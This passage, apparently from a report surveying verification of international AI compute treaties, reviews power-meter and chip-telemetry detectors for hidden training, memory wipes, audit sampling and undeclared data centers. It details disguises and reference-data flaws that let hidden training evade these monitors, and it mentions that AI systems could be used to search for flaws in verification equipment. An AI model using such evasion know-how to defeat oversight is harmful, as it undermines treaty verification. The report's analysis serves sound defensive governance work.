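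The rhythm of a real training run drifts, for example when one chip overheats and the others must wait. The detector therefore divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then finds the strongest path of frequencies that shifts only slowly from one piece to the next. The method comes from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

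At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even with the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%.

The researchers tested eight kinds of disguise. Only one, which made the training steps extremely irregular, was effective against the detector. Its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute recordings and did not reduce computing speed, but it made learning less efficient: in a test with a small model of 30 million weights, the disguised run needed 93% more computation to achieve the same result. A state with spare chips might accept the extra computation.

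A verifier can combine evidence from many recordings, as in the earlier tests for slow leaks. Over a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run, the detector caught 87% of 200 runs that used the strongest disguise. Watching for longer would hardly have helped, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 26 runs it missed. The 87% detection rate is well above the 20% needed to deter the government in the earlier example when its gain is limited, but below the 96% needed when the gain is decisive.

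All of these results come from simulations. The simulated training is based on published power measurements, but the researchers had to design the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Some honest work, such as large batches of inference, also has a regular rhythm, and so do the chips' own power controls. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could hide training by smoothing out its rhythm, and operators may install storage anyway to protect the power grid. A second meter between the storage and the chips would solve this problem if inspectors could place it there.

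Detection also depends on the size of the hidden run. In most of the simulations, training accounted for 90% of the AI chips' peak power. The detector still found every run when that share fell to 20%, but the researchers didn't test smaller shares. A pod of 256 chips is only about 0.1% of a 200,000-chip data center, so a meter on the building's supply would probably miss training in a single pod. To detect it, the verifier would need a meter for each pod or rack.

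### Sensors on individual chips

Power readings taken closer to the chip contain much more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 1,610 five-second recordings. These covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, 25 types of non-AI activity, and training disguised as inference in four ways. A classifier sorted the undisguised recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Training is easiest to recognize when the chip updates the weights, because power use briefly drops during this step, which is limited by memory speed.

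For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training without having learned from examples of that disguise. The detection rate fell to 48–88% for the fourth, which mixed inference with updates to a small fraction of the weights. A rule that checks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule after finding the weakness, and nobody has tested how a prover might respond to it. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

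This kind of classifier needs examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The study used the same type of chip, 23.4 hours of recordings and a small model of 168 million weights. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden in inference, typically within three seconds.

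The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time, and less than half an hour was inference. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 chips would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would need a way to combine evidence from many chips before sending an inspector.

The greater risk is that the monitor depends on reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the prover's chip. One set of recordings trains the monitor to recognize permitted work. A second set determines the alarm level, which 95% of the permitted recordings stay below. If a declared workload is missing from both sets, the monitor raises false alarms. In one test, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately.

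Other mistakes make it fail silently. When the second set included a declared workload that the first set lacked, the alarm level rose so far that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. An inspector could cause this by accident. The monitor can also fail silently if the operator runs training while the verifier records the reference. When training made up about 5% of the second set, the monitor no longer detected the hidden training that most resembled declared work. It still flagged ordinary training, so a test with an ordinary training run would have wrongly suggested that the monitor was working.

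Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. They should also record on several days, because in one check a monitor using references from a single session flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

Kimpson also ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on these recordings. The first missed one form of hidden training entirely. The second caught it but classified all prompt processing as training, although every inference service has to process prompts. Both studies used the same type of chip in the same laboratory, so the results suggest that a classifier may not transfer well even between similar setups.

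### Readings from the chip itself

AI chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine such readings, taken once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of Nvidia chip, some with up to eight chips working together. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they left one type of chip out of the training data, accuracy on that type was still at least 99.8%.

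They also ran five rounds in which they designed disguises against the current classifier and then retrained it. The final classifier identified an average of 95.2% of recordings with disguises it had not seen before, not counting those designed with knowledge of the classifier. The hardest disguise of that kind reduced detection to 43%. Training across several chips was easier to catch, with a detection rate of 99.6% or more.

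This is the broadest of the hardware studies but the least suitable for a treaty, because the prover controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method requires tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel to the verifier and protected monitoring software. Without these, the prover could replay readings from a day when it complied. Kimpson and colleagues write that these protections don't exist yet.

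The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Evidence | Hardware | What the verifier needs first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues on hidden computation | Total energy | Individual A100 chips | Proof that the declared work ran | Used the chip's own energy counter |
| Kimpson and colleagues on training rhythms | Changes in power use | None, simulation only | Recordings of permitted work to set the alarm level | No data from a real data center |
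| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | One H200 | Examples of training, inference and other work | Four disguises and short recordings |
| Kimpson | Supply current | One H200 | Reliable recordings of all declared work | One small model and little test data for inference |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip | Nine types of chip | Examples of training, inference and other work | The prover could falsify the readings |

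### Memory challenges

A verifier can also check what is in the chips' memory. In the memory challenge that Cankaya describes, a device controlled by the verifier requests a random piece of the data that the prover claims to hold and measures how long the answer takes. Reading from a server's own memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching the data from another server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds, at least ten times as long. The timing on a carefully tuned connection varies by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable.

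A challenge can confirm that an approved model is in memory, but the verifier also wants to know whether anything else is there. To check, it can fill the entire memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then request random pieces. If all the answers are correct and arrive in time, the random data must have replaced whatever was there before. Cankaya calls this verifiable wiping.

A memory check needs fairly few requests to detect a hidden model. A 16-gigabyte model would occupy 0.08% of a pod with 20 terabytes of chip memory. If the prover left out that share of the random data, about 3,700 random requests would reveal the omission with 95% probability. The challenge has to cover all the memory that the prover could use quickly, because the verifier may not be able to tell the memories of closely connected chips apart.

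Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes. Sending 20 terabytes of random data at 100 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes, which is consistent with that estimate. Doing this once a week would take up about 0.3% of the pod's time, plus the time to reload the model. Wiping the servers' disks would take hours.

Regular wiping would limit long training runs inside a single pod, one of the main gaps left by taps and traffic caps. At the speed assumed earlier, a pod of 256 H100 chips can perform about 6 × 10²² operations in a week. Wiping all memory and disks weekly would therefore keep any single run below the draft agreement's limit of 10²³ operations for fine-tuning. To continue a run after a wipe, the prover would have to move its progress out of the pod beforehand, which taps or a cap on the pod's links could make difficult. The verifier would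 also have to make sure that the reloaded model contained no hidden data.

Memory checks are still mostly a plan. Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a device on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing. Most earlier experiments placed the timing device inside the server or right next to the chip. Amodo's wiping experiments are at an early stage. Disks may also have spare capacity that nobody can erase from outside, and there is no general procedure for challenging memory while a service is running. Physically disconnecting the pod during the wipe would make the timing less important but would interrupt service for customers.

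### Comparing declared work with the hardware's capacity

Resource accounting means checking whether the declared work would have kept the hardware busy. The verifier estimates how much computing time, memory and memory bandwidth the declared work required, and compares this with what the chips can provide. Any unexplained capacity is an upper limit on hidden work. Cankaya suggests combining several sources of evidence. Taps record how many tokens the chips produced, memory challenges show what the chips were storing, and exact replays show how efficiently the software used the chips.

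Suppose a pod can produce 385,000 tokens per second, Cankaya's estimate for 256 chips at full use. If the taps record 5% fewer than that over a day, the pod could have produced about 1.7 billion more tokens. The verifier must decide whether the pod was idle for part of the day, the requests were unusually demanding or the prover was hiding something.

The estimate of full capacity is the weak point, because how fast a chip can generate answers depends on prompt length, batch size and software. Memory speed usually limits that rate, so the chip's arithmetic units may be partly idle even when the chip seems fully occupied. A prover could also understate how fast its software runs. Cankaya reports that others are working on resource accounting but hadn't published their results, so there is no measured error rate to compare with the 5% in the example.

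Customer demand also varies, so an honest data center will have idle chips. A power meter can help check that they are idle, but only partly. Under the formula from Kimpson and colleagues, an A100 with no declared work could still hide computation worth about 26% of its capacity, because its overhead is uncertain. It would be easier to require the operator to disconnect unused chips from power, since a disconnected chip can't compute.

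### Which methods can find covert inference?

Most of the detectors in this section can't find covert inference. The detector for training rhythms doesn't pick up inference, and the classifiers by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari would correctly label the work as inference but wouldn't show that it was covert.

Kimpson's monitor might detect a prover secretly using a different model, though the study did not test this. The monitor flags anything that differs from the declared work, and it flagged all reading of prompts when the reference recordings included none. An unapproved model also has to occupy memory, so a verifier could in principle leave no room for one by keeping all the spare memory filled with random data. No one has yet developed a way to do this during normal operation.

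When the prover uses the approved model for a banned purpose, these differences disappear. The weights in memory are the declared ones, and the chip performs the same kind of operations at the same power. Only the amount of work differs, so the verifier has to rely on limits from energy use or resource accounting. These could expose a pod that spends much of its time on undeclared requests, but not a small number of requests. The influence campaign described earlier, with 100,000 posts a day of 50 tokens each, would take 0.015% of a single pod's output capacity, far below the error of any method here.

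Exact replay might still catch a covert request that shares a batch with declared ones, because it could change their rounding errors. If the covert request runs in its own batch, it leaves no such trace. The verifier's only evidence would then be a fraction of a second of missing computing time, which could equally mean that the chip was idle.

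## When is a verification regime sufficient?

No combination of taps, caps, meters and memory checks would reliably catch a single covert question to an approved model. A regime can still be sufficient if the violations it misses do too little harm to matter. Cankaya sets this goal in his system overview, where he says the verifier should be very likely to catch any evasion large enough to have consequences.

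To test whether a verification regime is sufficient, the verifier identifies the smallest violation that would defeat the agreement's purpose and the largest violation the regime could miss. The regime passes if the violation it could miss is smaller, by some margin, and if it would detect anything larger than that before the harm was done.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a test of this kind. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to build one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency also sets detection deadlines based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within one month, and of plutonium still in spent fuel, which a state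 would first have to extract, within three months.

The IAEA finds missing nuclear material mainly by accounting. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), each facility lists the type, amount, form and location of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA compares these lists with its inspectors' measurements, open sources and information from other states. About once a year, it draws a conclusion about each state.

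Computation is harder to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can still detect that a kilogram of plutonium is missing a year later, but a computation leaves no material to measure, so evidence of it has to be recorded as it runs. It is also harder to decide what amount of computation matters. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and the amount falls as algorithms improve.

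### How small a violation matters?

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is very strict for this reason. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Earlier sections use these training limits. The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

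Baker and colleagues look for larger violations, involving thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller projects. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 400 trillion useful operations per second each, 2,000 H100 chips perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. If this were the smallest run a regime could detect, it would miss runs several times larger than the draft treaty allows.

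Other proposals set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found strict limits in four, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A regime that could miss a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would be sufficient for three of those four, but not for the draft treaty.

How quickly a regime must detect a violation also depends on the threat. If a covert training run takes five months, monthly audits may be enough. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a much faster threat, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that the process could finish within days. States would respond to a violation by destroying the violator's data centers, but a violator who had several days could first copy the model's weights to another location.

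### What a clean audit proves

As explained earlier, *k* random checks detect a false share *p* with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. After an audit, the verifier needs this formula in reverse. Suppose that 3,000 checks find nothing wrong. If 0.1% of the records had been false, the chance of such a clean result would have been

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

After *k* clean checks, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the false share is below about 3/*k*. After 3,000 clean checks, for example, that limit is about 0.1%.

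In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.1% is 200 chips. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 145 days. A single clean audit therefore doesn't rule out a run that would break the draft treaty within five months.

Daily audits work much better. If the verifier makes 3,000 checks every day, a prover who misreports 0.1% of the work has a 5% chance of going undetected for one day and a 0.25% chance of going undetected for two. In two days, the 200 chips would have completed only about 1.4% of the run.

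The prover can't avoid detection by running the workload faster or slower. The fleet performs about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁴ operations uses about 14% of one day's capacity, whether the prover finishes it in a day or spreads it over months. At 3,000 checks a day, more than 400 would fall on the run in either case. Even 21 checks a day would have about a 95% chance of catching the run before it finished.

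These results depend on several assumptions:

- Every hour of chip time has the same chance of being in the sample. If the verifier simply picked records at random, the prover could describe a pod's work for a whole day in one false record among billions.
- Every false record fails its check. If only half of them fail, the verifier needs twice as many checks. If the prover finds a way to falsify records that always passes, no number of checks will help.
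- The 200 chips can work together at the assumed speed. If they are scattered across pods with capped links, the run will take much longer.

Most importantly, the hidden work must have left a record for the verifier to detect it. If the prover declares 200 chips broken and secretly trains a model on them without leaving a record, the verifier could make three million checks and all of them would pass.

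*Fides* simulates a device that slips one covert training step into each round of declared inference. Sampling catches it about 46% of the time in a single round and more than 99.7% of the time within ten rounds. A cryptographic method catches it every time, because the device can't prove that its records contain no forbidden operation when they do. But both methods rely on the device's own records, so neither would detect an operation the device never recorded.

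The verifier therefore has to add the share of chip time that no record explains to the share whose records could be false. If resource accounting leaves 5% of the fleet's capacity, or 10,000 chips, unexplained, that is 50 times as many chips as the audit could miss. Those 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. More random checks would hardly improve the regime until the verifier can explain much more of that capacity.

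### Which rules can each placement support?

The next table compares three possible rules with different tap placements. It assumes that the verifier has limited leaks from the whole site to 1 kilobit per second, that replays are exact, and that a large training run means 10²⁴ operations. "Fails" means that a serious violation could continue without leaving evidence at the taps.

| Position of the taps | No large training | Approved models only | No banned uses |
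|---|---|---|---|
| Outside links | Fails: a whole run, if the model stays inside | Fails: an unapproved model that is already inside | Fails: undeclared requests with short answers |
| Each pod's outside links, with no other links between pods | Fails: a run in one pod, which takes 113 days on 256 chips | Fails: an unapproved model on the servers' own disks | Fails: undeclared requests that start inside the pod |
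| Storage network and links between pods | Fails: a run in one pod | Fails: an unapproved model on the servers' own disks | Fails: the same undeclared requests |
| Links between servers | Holds: a run on one eight-chip server would take ten years | Partly: an unapproved model small enough for one server | Partly: requests that stay on one server or are too brief for the sample |
| Checks to add | Power meters for each pod, regular memory wipes, a limit on pod size | Memory checks, inspection of disks | Screening of prompts and answers, proof that the chips had no spare time |

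Some of these results would change with a different limit. Taps around each 256-chip pod would be enough to rule out large-scale training as Baker and colleagues define it, but taps around pods as large as Google's would not.

The last column mixes two problems. Some banned uses leave a record, because the prompt and the answer pass through a tap in the normal way. At the request rate Cankaya assumes, 200,000 chips would handle about 1.7 billion requests a day. If an influence campaign sent 100,000 requests a day, 3,000 daily checks would have a 16% chance of including one on any given day and a 99% chance within a month. The checking program would still have to recognize the request as part of a campaign. Cankaya expects this to be hard to define in code and suggests using AI agents as inspectors. If a military planner asked a single banned question, the chance of sampling it would be about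 one in 580,000.

Banned uses that leave no record are harder to rule out, because the verifier has to show that the chips had no time for them. Better tap placement helps only a little. It may be more realistic to look for large campaigns of banned use and accept that individual questions will go undetected.

If no check is good enough for some of the chips, the parties can switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the draft treaty requires this wherever verification can't provide assurance, and also requires continuous monitoring to confirm that the chips stay off. Switching chips off can always make a regime sufficient, but the operator loses the use of them. So better verification mostly increases how much permitted work can continue.

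### How detailed does the evidence have to be?

Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, a single run of data through a model, such as the one that produces a token. This evidence would identify the models that ran, and it could also help check compliance with rules that nobody has written yet. Because the prover keeps the original data, the verifier can recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate what future programs might detect. Cankaya isn't sure this is the right goal and asks readers whether it is too ambitious.

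Supporters of interconnect limits accept much coarser proof. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe taps as similar to interconnect limits but more involved. Scher and colleagues would also start with a coarse distinction between running existing models and training new ones. At first, they would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. They expect more precise controls to later allow more uses with fewer inspections.

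Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so the regime could still work if one layer failed.

Much of this disagreement comes from having different rules in mind, since a ban on large training runs needs less detailed evidence than a ban on certain uses. The rest is about what governments will want to restrict and how soon. If reinforcement learning and AI-run research drive most future progress, a rule that only separates training from inference will lose much of its value, and Cankaya's approach becomes more attractive. If an agreement has to take effect within months, a cap has the advantage of being simpler to install. But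 a cap leaves nothing to re-examine, so if the parties later agree on stricter rules, the verifier will know little about what ran under the cap.

### What happens when a check fails?

A failed check doesn't identify its cause, which Cankaya notes could be an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case. A prover that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less reason to fear detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

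False alarms can outnumber real ones because most sites are probably honest. Suppose an agreement covers 100 data centers, and one of them is cheating. Each year, the regime has a 90% chance of catching the cheater and a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each honest site. On average, it will produce 0.9 real alarms and 0.99 false ones a year, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than real.

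Technical errors can also hide deliberate misreporting. If one in 10,000 honest records fails its check, 3,000 checks a day will produce about two failures a week. Nobody has measured this rate for a complete system. If the verifier knows only that the honest rate is between one and two in 10,000, a prover whose true rate is one could misreport another one in 10,000 records and stay within the expected range. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, that is equivalent to the work of 20 chips. Those chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a ban on large training runs could tolerate this much uncertainty. But at 2,000 tokens per second per chip, they could produce about 3.5 billion tokens a day for banned purposes.

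The pattern of failures can help identify the cause. If the verifier finds one false record, it could challenge ten more from the same pod. If a random bit flip caused the failure, all ten would probably pass. If the prover had secretly given 200 of the pod's 256 chips to another workload, the chance of all ten passing would be less than one in a million. This test works well for covert training, which needs chips that are close together. Covert inference is harder to identify this way because the prover can spread it across many pods.

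Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they use it, so that they know which false alarms are common and what causes them. They would also have to agree on a procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage, until it is clear whether an alarm was caused by error or malice. He doesn't specify the stages. It could help to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest. They note that nuclear inspectors can already presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide.

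Cankaya warns that the verifier could also abuse the procedure by using its equipment to cause faults, each of which would leak one bit of the prover's secrets. He proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate, above which the verifier's equipment would come under suspicion.

### Do more layers make a regime safe?

Suppose that each of Baker and colleagues' six layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation. If the layers are fully independent, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

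1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each layer has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 6%. The verifier could instead wait until two layers raise an alarm, which would reduce false alarms to about 0.15% and detection to 89%. That would be a good trade for many violations, but 89% is below the 96% needed to deter a government that expects a decisive gain.

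Layers that share a weakness give less protection. If there is a 20% chance that the prover has found a way around all six at once, the chance of detection falls from 98% to 79%, and adding more layers with the same weakness could not raise it above 80%.

Some shared weaknesses are easy to identify. Taps, power meters and memory checks all depend on guards to keep the prover away from the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that secured computers analyze the data from both taps and sensors, so a flaw in those computers could affect both layers. Whistleblower programs, interviews and much intelligence work depend on someone who knows about the violation and is willing to talk, so a small, loyal team could defeat all three. Forethought adds that a violator might use millions of AI systems to search for flaws in the verification equipment, which could expose several technical layers at once.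 It proposes safeguards against such searches in AI models everywhere.

The strongest combination is one technical layer and one that relies on people, because a flaw in a tap doesn't make employees less likely to report violations. Adding a third sensor protected by the same guards would help much less. The IAEA applies a similar principle. According to Krawec, its system works because it compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and with information from outside sources.

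### Undeclared data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small an undeclared data center would have to be for nobody to be able to find it. The next table shows their findings and how long each number of H100 chips would take to reach the lowest and highest limits in the proposals they compared.

| Undeclared chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations | How visible is the facility? |
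|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | Allowed without monitoring under the draft treaty |
| 100 | 289 days | 790 years | Fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 8 years | Usually visible to satellites unless the operator hides it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

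Under the draft treaty, a container with 100 chips could complete a banned training run in less than ten months. Even a permitted group of 16 chips could pass 10²² operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in about 18 days.

The claim that satellites can find facilities with 10,000 chips is uncertain because it rests on a single open-source analysis, which detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but if a state deliberately hid a data center's cooling equipment, the facility would be harder to find than the ordinary ones in the sample.

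Counting chips provides another limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that a more thorough search would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips should be easier to track because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them.

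If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, undeclared chips are probably the weakest part of any regime, because a government that could misuse 200 declared chips might have 10,000 undeclared ones. A hidden facility would need close to 100,000 chips to be useful if the limit were 10²⁷ operations, so the verifier would have a much better chance of finding it.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared data centers. They think monitoring can work there even with very low limits, because inspectors can watch each chip and cut the power if necessary. But taps don't monitor individual chips, so a regime that relied mainly on taps wouldn't have this advantage.

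Verifying a treaty that also restricts research requires detecting even smaller workloads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations. Scher calls research at this scale effectively undetectable. The first experiments could remain hidden, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

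For such research, Scher relies mostly on people, such as whistleblowers and inspectors. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher also proposes copying a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets its members demand an inspection of any facility at short notice and doesn't let the host country refuse. No state has ever used this right, so there is no evidence of how it works in a serious dispute. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its previous level.

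### How much of this can engineers build today?

*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, some with existing hardware and others only with major investments. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical layers, which they expect a determined state could get around until research has made substantial progress. They expect that whistleblower programs and interviews could start with relatively little preparation.

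Amodo's account of its own work supports the cautious view. The company expects verification tools to gradually become more robust and precise. It describes its pilot with taps and recomputation as work in progress, along with its projects on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. It wants verifiers to combine these tools with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The Amodo grades that *Fides* reports show where the gaps are. Methods for recomputing a model's outputs are under active development. Nobody has started on software that makes inference fully reproducible, or on new types of taps. The devices that remove covert channels and the security of the computers that perform the replays are not on track. (*Fides* gives the total as 17 tasks, but the grades it lists add up to 18, including an "uncertain" for memory wipes.)

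Several calculations in this section depend on the unfinished parts. The sampling results assume that a replay always exposes a false record, which requires reproducible inference. The table of placements assumes a leak limit of 1 kilobit per second, which requires the devices that remove covert channels.

Memory wipes may be closer to practical use. *Memory Wipes* (samdorey) estimates that wiping one server tray with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. This excludes the disks, where a prover could store a hidden model.

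Amodo also asks companies and governments to say which claims they most need to verify, because some tools can support several rules and others only one. Engineers can't decide whether a regime should be able to detect 200 misused chips or 10,000 until the parties say which violations they consider serious. The proposed limits on training still differ by a factor of 1,000.
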